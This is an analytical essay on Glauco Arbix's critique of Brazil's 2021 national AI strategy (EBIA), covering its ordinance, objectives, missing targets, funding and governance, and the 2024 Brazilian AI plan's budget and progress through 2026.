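# Glauco Arbix's critique of Brazil's 2021 national AI strategy

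## The 2021 strategy and Arbix's position as a critic

The Estratégia Brasileira de Inteligência Artificial (EBIA) is Brazil's national strategy for artificial intelligence. The Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation (MCTI) issued it in April 2021 under then-minister Marcos Pontes. Its roughly fifty pages cover research, schooling, jobs, industry, public services, policing and the ethics of automated decisions. Glauco Arbix, a sociologist at the University of São Paulo (USP), is one of its critics. He has headed Finep, the federal innovation funding agency, and Ipea, the federal institute for applied economic research.

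### How the ministry made the strategy

Pontes signed ordinance 4.617 on 6 April 2021, and the official gazette published it on 9 April. In the ministry's daily bulletin for 12 April, MCTI's *Ministro Marcos Pontes celebra 60 anos do voo de Yuri Gagarin* (2021), he called the publication a dream come true. He also linked it to eight AI research centres that the ministry was setting up, and said he expected to deliver the first four soon.

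The ordinance establishes the strategy, states its purposes and assigns MCTI its duties, according to the ministry's slide presentation, *Estratégia Brasileira de Inteligência Artificial*. The strategy itself is an annex. Pontes replaced that annex through ordinance 4.979, dated July 13, and the new text took effect when the gazette published it on July 15.

Work on the text had begun in 2019. A federal strategy for digital transformation had already marked AI as a priority in 2018, and in March 2020 the ministry listed it among its priority research areas for 2020 to 2023. The process had three parts, according to the July annex (MCTI, 2021). The ministry hired AI consultants through a cooperation project with UNESCO to study the technology's social and economic effects, and sent academic specialists a questionnaire on subjects from health care to ways of attracting research-minded companies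 to Brazil. It also compared national and foreign experience. The third part was a public consultation from 12 December 2019 to 3 March 2020, which drew about 1,000 contributions. Antunes and Vicentin, in *Análise da Consulta Pública sobre Estratégia Brasileira de Inteligência Artificial*, note that the consultation ran on Participa.br, a federal website for public participation. The ministry also incorporated the five principles for responsible AI that the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, had adopted in May 2019 and that Brazil had endorsed.

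The annex opens with a mostly unflattering diagnosis. Brazil spent 1.27% of its GDP on research and development, compared with an OECD average of 2.39%. In the national database of researchers' CVs, the ministry found 4,429 people working on AI in October 2019, mostly in universities and public research centres, with few in technology companies. A chart in the ministry's illustrated edition, *Estratégia Brasileira de Inteligência Artificial* (MCTI, 2021), shows 26 AI startups in Brazil in 2018, compared with 1,393 in the United States.

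### Objectives, axes and actions

EBIA's general objective is to boost the development and use of AI in order to advance science and solve concrete Brazilian problems, with priority for the areas where the benefits could be greatest. Six specific objectives go with it:

- contribute to ethical principles for responsible AI
- promote sustained investment in AI research and development
- remove barriers to innovation
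- train professionals
- stimulate Brazilian AI innovation in an international setting
- foster cooperation between public bodies, companies and research centres

The ministry added that these could later lead to more specific actions. Nine thematic axes sit below them, three cross-cutting and six "vertical". Under the axes are the 73 "strategic actions" that EBIA proposes.

| Axis | Type | Actions | An example, abridged |
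|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation, regulation and ethical use | Cross-cutting | 12 | Map legal and regulatory barriers to AI |
| AI governance | Cross-cutting | 15 | Create a Brazilian AI observatory |
| International aspects | Cross-cutting | 4 | Encourage exports of Brazilian AI systems |
| Qualifications for a digital future | Vertical | 9 | Set up technology training for teachers |
| Workforce and training | Vertical | 6 | Encourage companies to retrain staff continuously |
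| Research, development, innovation and entrepreneurship | Vertical | 7 | Define priority areas for AI investment |
| Application in productive sectors | Vertical | 4 | Build networks between startups and smaller firms |
| Application in government | Vertical | 10 | Use AI in at least 12 federal services by 2022 |
| Public security | Vertical | 6 | Draft a data protection law for public security |

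Each axis has a chapter with some pages of background followed by a list of actions, most of them a single sentence. The public security chapter, for instance, discusses Brazilian police's use of facial recognition and cites a study of 151 arrests made with the technology in four states in 2019. Researchers had information on race for 42 of the people arrested, and 90.5% of those were Black. The chapter's actions include supervision of AI in policing, impact reports before agencies begin monitoring people, and effective means for those people to respond.

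Thirteen of the strategy's 73 actions open with the verb *estimular*, to encourage, and another eight with *promover*, to promote. A typical one, from the workforce axis, reads in full: "Encourage the retention of specialised ICT talent in Brazil." Others are more detailed. One would have public bodies require ethically sound AI in their tenders, such as facial recognition systems with a false positive rate "below a given threshold", but the ministry did not specify the threshold. The action on federal services includes both a number and a date.

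The ministry was cautious about regulation. It wanted more study of AI's effects in different sectors before any new rules, and advised against regulation that might unnecessarily limit innovation. If rules proved unavoidable, it preferred that they build on existing law and depend on the level of risk in each use.

### What a ministerial ordinance can do

Pontes issued EBIA as a *portaria*, a ministerial order that ranks below a law, which Congress passes, and a decree, which the president signs. In the July ordinance, MCTI cites article 87 of the Constitution, which lets ministers issue instructions for carrying out laws and decrees and act within the powers the president has given or delegated to them. This authority allowed Pontes to direct his own ministry's secretariats and programmes, including how much weight they give to AI when they invite research proposals. He could also steer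 the agencies MCTI supervises, within the laws and statutes that govern them.

The MCTI minister could not give orders to other ministers. *Decreto nº 10.463, de 14 de agosto de 2020* (2020, Câmara dos Deputados text), which set out MCTI's remit at the time, directs the ministry to work with other federal bodies, the states and the municipalities towards guidelines for science policy. A good part of EBIA depends on this mandate to coordinate. For example, the education ministry and the National Education Council are responsible for the national school curriculum, and EBIA's action on it is to "evaluate the possibility" of an update. Most police forces answer to state governors, and Congress must pass any data protection law for public security, whoever drafts it.

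Congress votes on Brazil's federal spending through a four-year plan and an annual budget law, and the Constitution forbids the government from starting a programme that the annual budget law leaves out. A minister can therefore set priorities within the ministry's existing budget, but a portaria (ministerial order) cannot increase that budget or bind those of later years.

The government had backed related policies with presidential decrees, a stronger instrument than the one it used for EBIA. These policies were the 2018 digital transformation strategy, the 2019 plan for connected devices and the 2020 digital government strategy. The target of 12 federal services with AI comes from the digital government strategy, so it would have applied even without EBIA.

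Pontes later described EBIA's standing in much the same way. By 2025 he was a senator and rapporteur for a Senate evaluation of national AI policy. In the Senado Federal's *Plano de Trabalho* (2025), he treated EBIA as a guiding document that could count as the national policy for the time being, together with the costed plan the next government presented in 2024. He considered bill 2.338 of 2023 the text suited to defining the minimum elements of such a policy. The Senate had approved the bill in December 2024, but the lower house had not yet done so when he wrote.

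### Arbix's career and his stake in the subject

Arbix is a full professor of sociology at USP and works on innovation and Brazilian industry. From 2003 to 2006 he was president of Ipea and general coordinator of a strategy unit that advised the President of the Republic. He was president of Finep from 2011 to 2015, according to his USP profile, *Glauco Antonio Truzzi Arbix*. Between his terms at Ipea and Finep, he sat on the national science and technology council.

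In an interview with Barros (2011), *Presidente da Finep quer tornar a agência um banco de fomento*, given in his first year at Finep, Arbix said he wanted to turn the agency into a development bank that would back projects at the technological frontier. His pitch to companies was that if they wanted to develop technology, they should come to Finep. The thesis he had submitted for a senior qualification at USP, *Inovar ou Inovar* ("innovate or innovate"), dealt with Brazilian industry "between the past and the future".

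Arbix coordinates the Observatório da Inovação, a research group on innovation at USP's Institute of Advanced Studies. He is also head of humanities at the university's Center for Artificial Intelligence (C4AI), which is funded by IBM and FAPESP, the research foundation of São Paulo state. FAPESP's *Glauco Antonio Truzzi Arbix* lists both posts. *Economia do futuro precisa foco*, a March 2024 newspaper article on technology policy by Arbix, De Negri and Nader, still identifies him as a researcher at both bodies. He later became linked to a university chair in responsible AI, which he presented in the business daily *Valor Econômico* with a Google director as co-author (Pacheco, Freire and Arbix (2025)).

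Two of these connections affect how to read him. One is Finep, which is listed among MCTI's public companies in *Decreto nº 11.493, de 17 de abril de 2023* (2023), also from the Câmara dos Deputados. Any Brazilian AI strategy that involves grants or loans to companies is likely to go through Finep. EBIA did so at least on paper, since its annex suggests directing more of the national fund for scientific and technological development (FNDCT), which Finep administers, towards AI. When the ministry set up a governance committee with a working group for each axis, Finep became alternate coordinator of the group on research and innovation, according to the Comitê de Governança da EBIA's *Relatório de Acompanhamento* (2022). So when Arbix writes about how the state should fund technology, he is writing about the work of an agency he used to run. He knows how it works better than most critics would,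 but he may also be readier than most to think that the answer is to use it more.

The other connection is C4AI, which helped carry out the strategy. The centre joined the working group on legislation and ethics, where its funder IBM also had a seat. It then became a partner in the Observatório Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial (OBIA), which EBIA lists among its governance actions.

OBIA began as action 17 of the strategy's 73. The working group on governance, under Brazil's internet steering committee and its executive arm NIC.br, chose in 2021 to take it up first. The group wanted the observatory to track the use of AI in industry, farming, schools, hospitals, courts and government, along with research, training, jobs and political debate. It planned to draw data from researchers' CVs, official statistics and NIC.br's own surveys, and to collect some material automatically from websites.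 The observatory's first three tasks would be to measure how far people and organisations had adopted AI, to store and circulate material on the subject, and to exchange data among the existing AI centres.

In slides from May 2023, OBIA named four partners: NIC.br, C4AI, a strategic studies centre linked to MCTI, and Seade, São Paulo state's statistics foundation. The observatory was then a pilot with a trial website, and was still developing its visual identity and first set of indicators. Silva, Oliveira and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Brazilian Observatory for artificial intelligence* that the 2024 plan absorbed the project.

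The partnership belongs to C4AI as an institution, and the slides name no individuals. But Arbix leads one of the centre's areas, so he is not an outside observer of EBIA. The partnership could give him reason to want the strategy better funded, but also to soften his criticism of the ministry behind it.

The more optimistic of Arbix's pieces from around the time of the launch is *A inteligência artificial no Brasil e no Reino Unido*, a report that researchers from C4AI and the São Paulo research centre Cebrap wrote for the British embassy, in partnership with Brazil's foreign ministry. Arbix is listed first in the C4AI team. The team treated the national strategy, including MCTI's new AI centres, as work in progress. They expected Brazil to advance quickly and become a world reference in AI within a few years, provided it had stable technology policy, stable research funding, support for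 companies and more international cooperation. But the sponsors wanted to encourage British and Brazilian institutions to work together, so the report was unlikely to judge government policy harshly.

Arbix was much blunter in his teaching. In *Perspectivas para a CT&I no Brasil*, slides for a USP class on 29 November 2021, Arbix (2021) wrote that the government needed to overcome its "current negligence" towards science and technology. EBIA had come out less than eight months earlier, and MCTI was responsible for both the strategy and science and technology policy. The remark concerns the government's treatment of science and technology as a whole, as does the 2024 article with De Negri and Nader. A reader can derive an objection to EBIA from either text only by comparing it with the strategy itself.

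## Goals, budget and governance: what Arbix found missing

Arbix does not seem to have published an assessment of EBIA by name between its launch in April 2021 and the end of 2024. In those years he wrote and taught about Brazilian technology policy in general, and called for clear goals, reliable funding and defined governance. EBIA is weak on all three, to varying degrees, but any objection to it based on these standards is the reader's own inference.

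### What he wrote about the strategy itself

Arbix judges EBIA in only one text, which is late and favourable. In *Uma IA responsável não emergirá de forma automática*, Pacheco, Freire and Arbix (2025) wrote that Brazil "took positive steps" with the strategy and with PBIA, the costed plan of 2024. They added that the country could go further, and asked for regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of new technology), better digital infrastructure and more trained professionals. The praise takes up one sentence of an article presenting their USP chair in responsible AI, a joint project with Google. Pacheco is a former executive secretary of MCTI, and none of the three had much reason to criticise the ministry on that occasion, so the sentence is weak evidence of approval. But Arbix would have been unlikely to sign it if he thought EBIA worthless.

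Arbix's earlier texts do not mention EBIA. In the second half of 2021 he taught a USP course on innovation, and his slides for the fourth class, *Novo Ciclo tecnológico e Inteligência Artificial* (Arbix, 2021), included one on national AI strategies. It covered strategies from 2017 and 2018, so the omission of EBIA means little. His introduction to Revista USP's *Dossiê inteligência artificial na pesquisa científica* (2024) does not mention EBIA either. He may have commented on it in a newspaper interview or in his radio column on innovation, which Auspin, USP's innovation agency, announced in *Inovações na ciência e tecnologia guiam nova coluna da Rádio USP*.

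The closest he came to criticising it in 2021 was in the twelfth class of the same course, on 29 November. Arbix gave his students a list of five things a country should not do:

- lose the opportunities of the new technological cycle
- cut investment in science, innovation and education
- separate innovation from scientific research
- attack the universities and undermine science
- approve documents that lack a precise diagnosis, targets and clear priorities, "as if they were strategies"

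It is safer to read the last item as describing a habit of government, of which EBIA may have been one example. Arbix wrote "documents", in the plural, in a class about science policy as a whole, and the federal government had put out several digital plans and strategies since 2018. He could still plausibly have had EBIA in mind, since it was only months old and he works at an AI centre. The lawyer Eduardo Magrani made much the same complaint about EBIA that month. In Demarest's *Tendencias nacionais e internacionais em Estrategias de Inteligencia Artificial* (2021), he argued that the text lacked the basic elements that would justify calling it a strategy.

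### Goals and priorities

In *A economia do futuro precisa de foco e metas claras*, the March 2024 article in *Valor Econômico*, Arbix, De Negri and colleagues explain why they want clear goals. They start from "missions", concrete challenges that a government sets and then recruits companies and researchers to meet. Without clear targets, they argue, a mission drifts away from what Brazil needs to build a different kind of industry. A good mission has indicators that show whether it has succeeded or failed. Their best example is a research centre at USP's engineering school that aims to produce hydrogen at one dollar per kilogram within five years, without subsidy. The United States has given itself a decade to reach the same price.

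The article addressed the industrial policy that the next government had just launched. The authors wrote that the government's current plans had an "enormous gap" on AI. They did not mention EBIA, which was still in force. The word "enormous" suggests that they did not consider EBIA an adequate plan, though they may have been thinking only of industrial policy.

EBIA's diagnosis of Brazil's weaknesses is better than the complaint in the 2021 slides suggests, though that complaint may not have been about EBIA. The ministry gave figures for those weaknesses, but some were shaky, such as the figure of 26 AI startups in 2018. The report on Brazil and the UK that Arbix coordinated for the Embaixada Britânica gives a figure of 702, based on a survey by the startup platform Distrito and KPMG. Three years of growth cannot explain the gap. The lower figure probably covers only companies devoted entirely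 to AI, while the higher one includes firms that sell data analysis, chatbots and marketing tools. A ministry deciding how much support startups need would want to know which definition a figure uses.

EBIA falls further short of Arbix's standard on priorities. One of its 73 strategic actions is to define the priority areas for AI investment, so even after the public consultation, the ministry was still leaving that choice for later.

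EBIA's governance axis includes a Brazilian AI observatory, for example, but sets no deadline for it, no indicator of whether it is useful, and no budget or responsible body. The target is loose, because creating even a very small observatory would meet it. The working group on governance took charge of the action only later.

The table compares the observatory with EBIA's most specific action and with the 2024 article's proposal for a national network of AI research groups. The network would work on the large public databases held by the health service, the statistics institute and the education ministry's research institute.

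| | AI observatory (EBIA) | AI in federal services (EBIA) | Research network (Arbix and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | One observatory | At least 12 services | None |
| Deadline | None | 2022 | None |
| Indicator | None | Number of services | None |
| Money | None | None | None |
| Responsible body | None | None | Federal government, with partners |

In a student thesis, Cipriano (2022) concluded that EBIA provides no budget, deadlines or actors for its actions. That is nearly right, except that the action on federal services does have a deadline.

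Arbix's AI proposal does no better than the observatory, except that it is clearer who would coordinate it. The newspaper article summarized ideas that a working group of the Conselhão, a council that advises the president, had already presented to him, and the full proposal may have had more detail.

The 2021 slides have a similar problem. Arbix set out ten proposals for Brazilian science with three points each, and only one of the thirty points has both a number and a date. Four begin with *estimular* (to encourage), as many of EBIA's actions do. A ministry with two years and hired consultants should do better than a professor preparing a class, but outside the hydrogen example Arbix mostly asked for measurable goals, which is easier than writing them.

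### Money

Arbix wanted Brazil to stop the decline in science funding and agree on a long-term pact to bring research and development to 2% of GDP within ten years. This was his only point with a number and a date. He also proposed a national innovation fund that would draw on new revenue, FNDCT and parts of other funds. His reason was that the pandemic had sped up digital change and altered countries' standing in science, and that continued neglect would push Brazil to the margins. In the AI class, he put the 2020 investment of Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft at US$54 billion to give students a sense of scale.

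By 2024, Arbix and colleagues were also warning that Brazilian research institutions and companies lacked computers able to run the large generative models of the day efficiently. In the introduction to the Revista USP dossier, he called underfunding a "chronic" obstacle. A chronic problem would predate Pontes's time as minister, so EBIA could hardly have caused it.

The ministry agreed with Arbix about the problem, and EBIA itself points out how far Brazil's research spending falls short of the OECD average. But EBIA sets no target for that spending. It attaches no sum to its objective of "sustained investment" or to its suggestion to direct more of FNDCT towards AI.

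In fairness to the ministry, a ministerial order cannot create budget money, and Arbix's 2% would have needed Congress, several governments and many private companies. But estimating costs requires no legal power. The 2024 *Plano Brasileiro de IA* breaks down R$23.03 billion by source and notes that the part from the ordinary budget still needs confirmation every year. MCTI could have published a rough figure with a similar warning in 2021.

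Brazil also had funding for AI that did not depend on EBIA. In 2019 FAPESP, the ministry and the internet steering committee opened a call for applied research centres. They planned to choose four proposals but chose six, according to Cetic.br, NIC.br's research centre on the information society. In late 2020 the ministry and Embrapii, which shares the cost of industrial research with companies, set up an AI network of 17 research units. The Embaixada Britânica report cites an estimate of about R$140 million in innovation from the network, including company contributions and the use of equipment. In its slide presentation, MCTI listed the research centres, the network and a startup programme alongside EBIA as separate measures.

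The objection that holds up is that the ministry did not connect the available money to the strategy, which is a narrower claim than that there was no money. A reader of EBIA in 2021 could not tell what the 73 actions would cost, which of them existing programmes would pay for, or which had no funding.

Arbix had seen firmer funding at his own centre, C4AI. FAPESP had promised it about US$500,000 a year for ten years, IBM was to match that, and USP was to match the two combined, for a total of roughly US$2 million a year. The sum was small by the standards of the companies on his slide, but it let C4AI's researchers plan a decade ahead, an assurance that EBIA gave to no one.

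### Who runs the strategy

Arbix's proposals on governance concern the whole science system. In the 2021 slides he asked for national governance that would be transparent and open to society. He also wanted to rebuild the national science and technology council so that it could shape programmes and the allocation of large investments. Arbix and colleagues give the reason in the 2024 article, where they argue that technology policy now involves so many instruments and institutions that a government has to define clearly who coordinates them.

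EBIA's "AI governance" axis mostly concerns how organisations should handle AI rather than who carries out the strategy. The ordinance makes MCTI responsible for monitoring and evaluation, but nobody was assigned responsibility for the individual actions. This mattered more for EBIA than it would for a narrower policy, since many of the actions depend on bodies that MCTI could not command.

The ministry responded by building some of the missing structure after publication, chiefly the governance committee and its working groups. The committee's executive secretariat then wrote a monitoring report of about sixty pages, which reviews the strategy axis by axis and covers events up to December 2021. The committee was still meeting in 2023, when Pontes was no longer minister and a different government was in office. The OBIA slides come from its seventh ordinary meeting, on 24 May that year. The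 final report on the research and innovation axis, which the ministry published on the federal government's website, gov.br, surveys AI initiatives in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China.

This answers much of the governance objection, since by the end of 2021 people were assigned to follow each axis and there was a published record of what they had been told. It does less to meet Arbix's wish for a body that can steer large investments. A committee under MCTI could coordinate and report, but it had no more power over other ministries' budgets than the minister did.

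The missing goals weakened the monitoring of EBIA. *Estratégia Brasileira para IA é um passo importante* (Nunes, 2021) reported that the ministry, in presenting the strategy, called for a policy "constantly monitored, evaluated and adjusted". Evaluation requires indicators, but the Comitê de Governança da EBIA was still proposing methods for building them, taken from academic publications. Its secretariat relied on the information it received, so it could record activity, such as meetings, calls for proposals and new centres, but had little basis for judging whether the strategy had made Brazil better off.

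The ministry also shortened the list of actions. In the priority list that Cetic.br describes, the governance axis went from 15 actions to one, the observatory, and the research and innovation axis went from seven to three. The ministry put the observatory ahead of the other 14 governance actions, but it regrouped the seven research and innovation actions, so that shorter list may not leave much out.

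Arbix had asked for focus, and this was a move towards it. It also happened to favour a project in which his own centre is a partner. But the action the ministry chose to put first was still only to create an observatory, with no deadline, budget or standard for judging the result.

More than four years after he signed the ordinance, Pontes proposed assessing the governance and "executive capacity" of EBIA and PBIA together and looking for gaps in how they operate. He made the proposal in his 2025 work plan for the Senado Federal.

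### The report for the British embassy

The report that Arbix coordinated for the British embassy is much friendlier to the government, so it can seem at first to contradict these criticisms. According to the report, the eight AI centres were the first strong signal of an AI policy, and Brazil's recent national plans were beginning to produce results. It also describes the country's legal framework for innovation as advanced and equal to those of countries at the frontier of science.

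The report contains no judgement of EBIA, however. A footnote describes the national AI policy as still under consultation and cites an interview with Paulo Alvim, then a secretary at MCTI. The team was collecting publication data in March 2021, a few weeks before Pontes signed the ordinance, so they were writing about a strategy that was not yet final. If the footnote refers to the public consultation, it was already out of date, because that consultation had closed a year earlier. At most, the report shows that Arbix was hopeful about the policy before he could read the final version.

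The authors were also more guarded than the report's tone suggests. In the Portuguese edition they acknowledge Brazil's "historic obstacles", above all its weak school system and the resulting inequality, and say they view the new technologies with a "cautious degree of positivity". The matching section of the English edition, the British Embassy's *Artificial intelligence in Brazil and the United Kingdom*, lacks this passage, so British investors and officials got a slightly more optimistic version. The authors interviewed and thanked Alvim and another MCTI director, among others, which is normal for such a report but does not encourage harsh criticism of the ministry.

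The chapters on Britain are more useful for understanding what Arbix wanted. His team describes how an independent review in 2017 led the British government to create an Office for AI, an AI Council and a centre for data ethics. They also cite Britain's target of raising research and development spending to 2.4% of GDP by 2027. They had no comparable target, deadline or set of responsible bodies to report for Brazil's federal government.

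## The industrial ambition Arbix wanted, and what the 2024 plan supplied

Arbix set out his own idea of technology policy in *Quais são os requerimentos e desafios para a inovação na era digital?*, a 2021 essay for Fundação Dom Cabral, a Brazilian business school. He asked why Brazilian companies so seldom develop new technology and what the state could do about it. Near the end, he writes that the government of the day disdained knowledge and attacked education, and that its plans had no room for a strategy of the size he had in mind. The same government issued EBIA, but Arbix is writing about its plans in general and does not mention EBIA in the essay.

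### Neither protection nor the free market

Arbix puts training qualified professionals ahead of acquiring technology, because a country cannot copy, absorb, adapt or develop technology without them. In his model, companies should then raise their productivity enough to compete abroad, even in a country with a home market as large as Brazil's. He also wants the whole country, not only individual firms, to aim to enter high-value global supply chains. The state, universities and companies would have to work together on this, partly to share the risk that projects fail.

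This breaks with import substitution, the policy of shielding local manufacturers so they can make what the country used to import. Arbix objects that Brazilian governments have usually aimed to fill gaps in domestic production chains or reduce the trade deficit, while the leading countries concentrate on efficiency and innovation. He expects Brazil to stay stuck with copies and outdated technology if it lacks contact with economies at the frontier. He also thinks it could repeat its failure in microelectronics in the 1970s and 1980s.

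He also dismisses the idea that free markets will produce innovation by themselves, calling it a "mythology". Companies are indispensable, he argues, but markets do not automatically keep pace with new technology. He thinks the state must coordinate the institutions, keep the law up to date and bring in the universities.

Arbix therefore wants the state to support companies without protecting them from competition. Support and protection can be hard to tell apart in practice, since a cheap loan may help one company export and another avoid competition. He offers no rule for distinguishing them, such as ending support for companies that never sell abroad.

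### Why companies settle for other people's technology

Any company developing something new takes the risk that it will not work or will not sell. Arbix argues that in Brazil, public institutions add to this uncertainty. Agencies have overlapping duties and compete with one another, the legal position is often unclear, and budgets go up and down. Governments also keep rewriting their long-term strategies.

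Companies add this uncertainty to the expected cost of innovation. A ten-year project worth the risk under stable rules may not be worth it if the grant could disappear in year three. Some companies spend more on insurance and safeguards, or make do with unsuitable equipment. Others choose easier projects or drop the long-term ones, and many wait for the government to rescue or protect them. Smaller companies suffer most. A large share of firms end up using technology that others developed, which is often not the most advanced. Arbix thinks it is pointless to urge companies in that position to attempt radical innovation.

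He concludes that companies are only partly to blame, and that a lack of money or support programmes does not explain the problem. Brazil's policy instruments resemble those of OECD countries, but its institutions rarely work as planned. On this view, a large budget would do little to help companies that doubt it will last.

The mechanism is plausible, and as a former head of Finep, Arbix had seen companies make these choices. But he offers little evidence for it. He notes that Brazil has little more than ten industrial robots per 10,000 employees, compared with a world average of 113 in 2019, which shows Brazil is behind but not why. His evidence on uncertainty itself is a pilot study of mobile phone makers in China. But he also ranks China among the technological leaders, so this kind of uncertainty cannot be enough to hold a country back.

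### Missions alongside ordinary funding

Brazilian agencies mostly fund innovation by choosing among projects that researchers and companies propose. Arbix would add agencies that instead start from missions, such as a vaccine or smart farming.

Arbix's main example is Darpa, the technology agency of the US armed forces. It has about 200 public employees and pays consortia of companies and universities to do research. He credits it with the internet and GPS, and notes that the United States later used the same model for energy. He does not want Brazil to copy Darpa, and he would keep the existing bottom-up funding because it has led to many advances.

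Arbix cites Embrapii, the industrial research funder, as evidence that Brazil can build new kinds of institution. The federal government created it in late 2013, when he was running Finep, and he praises it for speeding up companies' research. But it is only a partial precedent, because Embrapii backs projects that companies want to do, so its record is little guide to whether a Brazilian agency would choose good missions.

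Arbix also wants the new agencies to avoid the stop-start budgets that he says have disrupted research on dengue and chikungunya, but he does not explain how they would. A mission agency would depend on the same Congress and finance ministry as other public agencies, unless the law gave it protected revenue.

### Where the plan's money comes from

Under the next government, the president asked the national science and technology council for an AI plan in March 2024. The government presented the plan, PBIA, that July, with a budget of R$23.03 billion. *Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial*, a slide presentation Valadares gave as an MCTI director in August 2025, divides that budget by source. BNDES, the national development bank, is in the first row.

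| Source | R$ billion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Credit from FNDCT/Finep, BNDES and others | 12.72 | 55% |
| FNDCT grants | 5.57 | 24% |
| Federal budget, apart from those grants | 2.90 | 13% |
| Private sector | 1.06 | 5% |
| State-owned companies | 0.43 | 2% |
| Other | 0.36 | 2% |

More than half of the total is therefore loans to companies, and the R$2.90 billion from the yearly federal budget is provisional.

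The final text, MCTI and CGEE's *Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan* (2025), divides the same total by purpose. (CGEE is the strategic studies centre linked to the ministry.) Business innovation gets R$13.79 billion, or about 60%. Infrastructure and AI development get R$5.79 billion, public services R$1.76 billion, and training R$1.15 billion. Of the business money, R$9.1 billion is for AI projects that serve the missions of Nova Indústria Brasil, the industrial policy launched in 2024. Another R$2.3 billion is for data centres in Brazil. The ministry planned no FNDCT grants for either.

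In size, this is the industrial ambition that EBIA lacked. But a company has to repay a loan even if its project fails, so cheap credit works well for a factory that wants to install proven software and less well for a company trying to build something new. Arbix most wanted the state to share the risk of that second kind of project. He probably wouldn't object to credit as such, since he wanted to turn Finep into a development bank. But if he is right about how companies respond to uncertainty, most will borrow for fairly safe projects.

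### Skills, foreign markets and missions

Training comes first in Arbix's model, but it gets 5% of PBIA's budget. That share somewhat understates the effort, because the plan's business funding includes another R$700 million for placing specialists in companies and keeping talent in the country, and scholarships cost less than supercomputers. The need is still large, as MCTI and CGEE cite a projected shortage of 530,000 technology professionals between 2021 and 2025.

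The training results Valadares reported are mostly numbers of people reached. An AI course for small businesses had 40,000 sign-ups, and 716,000 students entered the first stage of a national AI olympiad. The government had trained 12,000 public servants, out of a target of 115,000 by 2026. These programs are useful for spreading basic knowledge, but Arbix wanted people who can develop technology. The scholarships for undergraduates, postgraduates and doctoral students abroad were still to come.

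The plan supports AI companies that want to expand abroad and aims to make Brazil a global hub for data centres, but it may also lead to more protection for domestic manufacturers. According to the plan, the industry ministry was reviewing import taxes and exemptions for data centre equipment, along with the local-production rules for very large servers, to help manufacturers in Brazil compete. These are tools of the import-substitution era. If the review leads to higher tariffs, Brazil's hardware makers will be protected, but universities and companies, including AI developers, will pay more for servers.

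MCTI and CGEE also put more weight on technological sovereignty than Arbix does. They want Brazil to depend less on foreign technology, though they allow for international partnerships. Software engineering professor Romes Heriberto de Araújo says in *Infraestrutura ainda é desafio para soberania digital* (Strickland and Borges, 2026) that total self-sufficiency is an illusion, because Brazil still relies on foreign chips and some foreign models. He would settle for models adapted to Portuguese, national control of data, the ability to audit systems, and skilled people. That goal is closer to Arbix's position, and Brazil could plausibly reach it by 2028.

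PBIA's missions are the part that sounds most like the 2021 essay. Nova Indústria Brasil has six, including "digital transformation of industry" and resilient health supply chains. These are closer to policy areas than to challenges in Arbix's sense, since a company could work on one for years and no one could tell whether it had succeeded.

A much smaller programme fits his model better. Finep asked public bodies to describe problems they wanted AI to solve, and offered grants for solutions. By August 2025, according to Valadares, 12 public bodies had put forward 31 challenges and Finep was backing 25 projects. One is a system that ranks chest X-rays by urgency for a public hospital in Porto Alegre. The public bodies had already approved proofs of concept for 16 of the projects.

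Here the state picks the problem, and the body with the problem judges the result. But the grants total R$74.7 million, about 0.3% of PBIA's budget. MCTI and CGEE also describe the first two calls as part of the existing situation, so the plan deserves only some of the credit.

The state, universities and companies cooperated more in drafting the plan than in monitoring it. About 300 people from 117 public, private and civil society institutions helped prepare it. The working group that oversees the plan has 18 members, all government bodies or public institutions, according to MCTI's *PBIA Working Group Launches Action Monitoring Dashboard* (2025). The group gives ministries and funding agencies a place to coordinate, which EBIA's critics had reason to want, but no university or private company has a seat.

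### What the government had spent by late 2026

The loans moved fastest. By August 2025 Finep had paid out R$5.7 billion in credit for AI, directly and through other lenders, or about 45% of all the credit in the plan. It had supported 787 projects, at an average of roughly R$7 million each, so these are mostly mid-sized investments. Valadares did not separate the loans companies took out because of PBIA from those they would have sought anyway, and Finep was lending for innovation long before the plan.

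Grants and research support were slower. The amounts that he itemised come to about R$530 million:

- R$275 million for 166 Embrapii projects
- R$125 million for more than 800 projects at CNPq, the federal research council
- R$74.7 million for the public-sector challenges
- R$52 million for four AI centres

This leaves out some programmes for which he gave no clear sum, and not all of it comes from FNDCT. Even so, it is small next to the R$5.57 billion in FNDCT grants that the plan promised. When PBIA was already a year old, several of its more ambitious actions, including large AI models in Portuguese and a national software stack, were still awaiting approval of the fund's investment plan for the year. Companies hoping to work on those models did not know when the money in the published budget would arrive.

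The count of actions looks better. By August 2025 the ministry had delivered or started 31% of them. MCTI reported that 25 of the 54 longer-term "structuring" actions had produced results by November and another 15 had begun. Some exceeded their targets. CNPq, for example, was supporting seven national AI research institutes, compared with the plan's target of four. But the agencies supply this information themselves, and an action can count as having results well before it is complete.

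The yearly budget remained uncertain. In January 2026 the government added R$1.36 billion to the budgets of the education and science ministries to make up for losses in Congress. ABC and SBPC's *Recomposição do orçamento aponta para novo ciclo de valorização das universidades* (2026), a joint statement by the national academy of sciences and a leading scientific society, welcomed the decision but pointed out that for CNPq and the postgraduate agency Capes, it only brought funding back to what the government had first proposed. The money was for universities and science in general, not just AI, but the episode illustrates what Arbix described, because nobody planning a project during the budget debate could have counted on the funding being restored.

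The supercomputer is the clearest test of whether the government could stick to a long-term project. The plan set aside R$1.8 billion for it, and in 2025 the ministry was still aiming for one of the five most powerful in the world. Meanwhile, it upgraded an existing machine, Santos Dumont, which reached 107th in the Top500 ranking.

On 12 August 2026, Jornal de Brasília's *Lula muda planos e deve gastar R$ 2 bi em dois supercomputadores* (2026) reported that the government now expected to buy two supercomputers, one American and one Chinese. Eight days later, the government announced a package that included R$1 billion for a supercomputer in the north-eastern state of Rio Grande do Norte and more than R$1.3 billion for advanced computing and chips, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo anuncia R$ 2,5 bi para IA, com supercomputador no RN* (2026). InfoMoney's *Brasil terá supercomputador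 entre os 10 maiores do mundo* (2026) reported that the goal was now a place among the world's ten largest supercomputers.

Jornal de Brasília put the package at R$2.5 billion, Veja's *Lula anuncia investimentos de R$ 2,3 bilhões em inteligência artificial* (2026) at R$2.3 billion, and Diário de Notícias' *Brasil anuncia pacote de 375 milhões para desenvolver IA e supercomputador* at R$2.2 billion. It includes a partnership with the Chinese companies Huawei and iFlytek. The Chinese cooperation also covers supercomputing capacity, so the second machine may have survived in another form.

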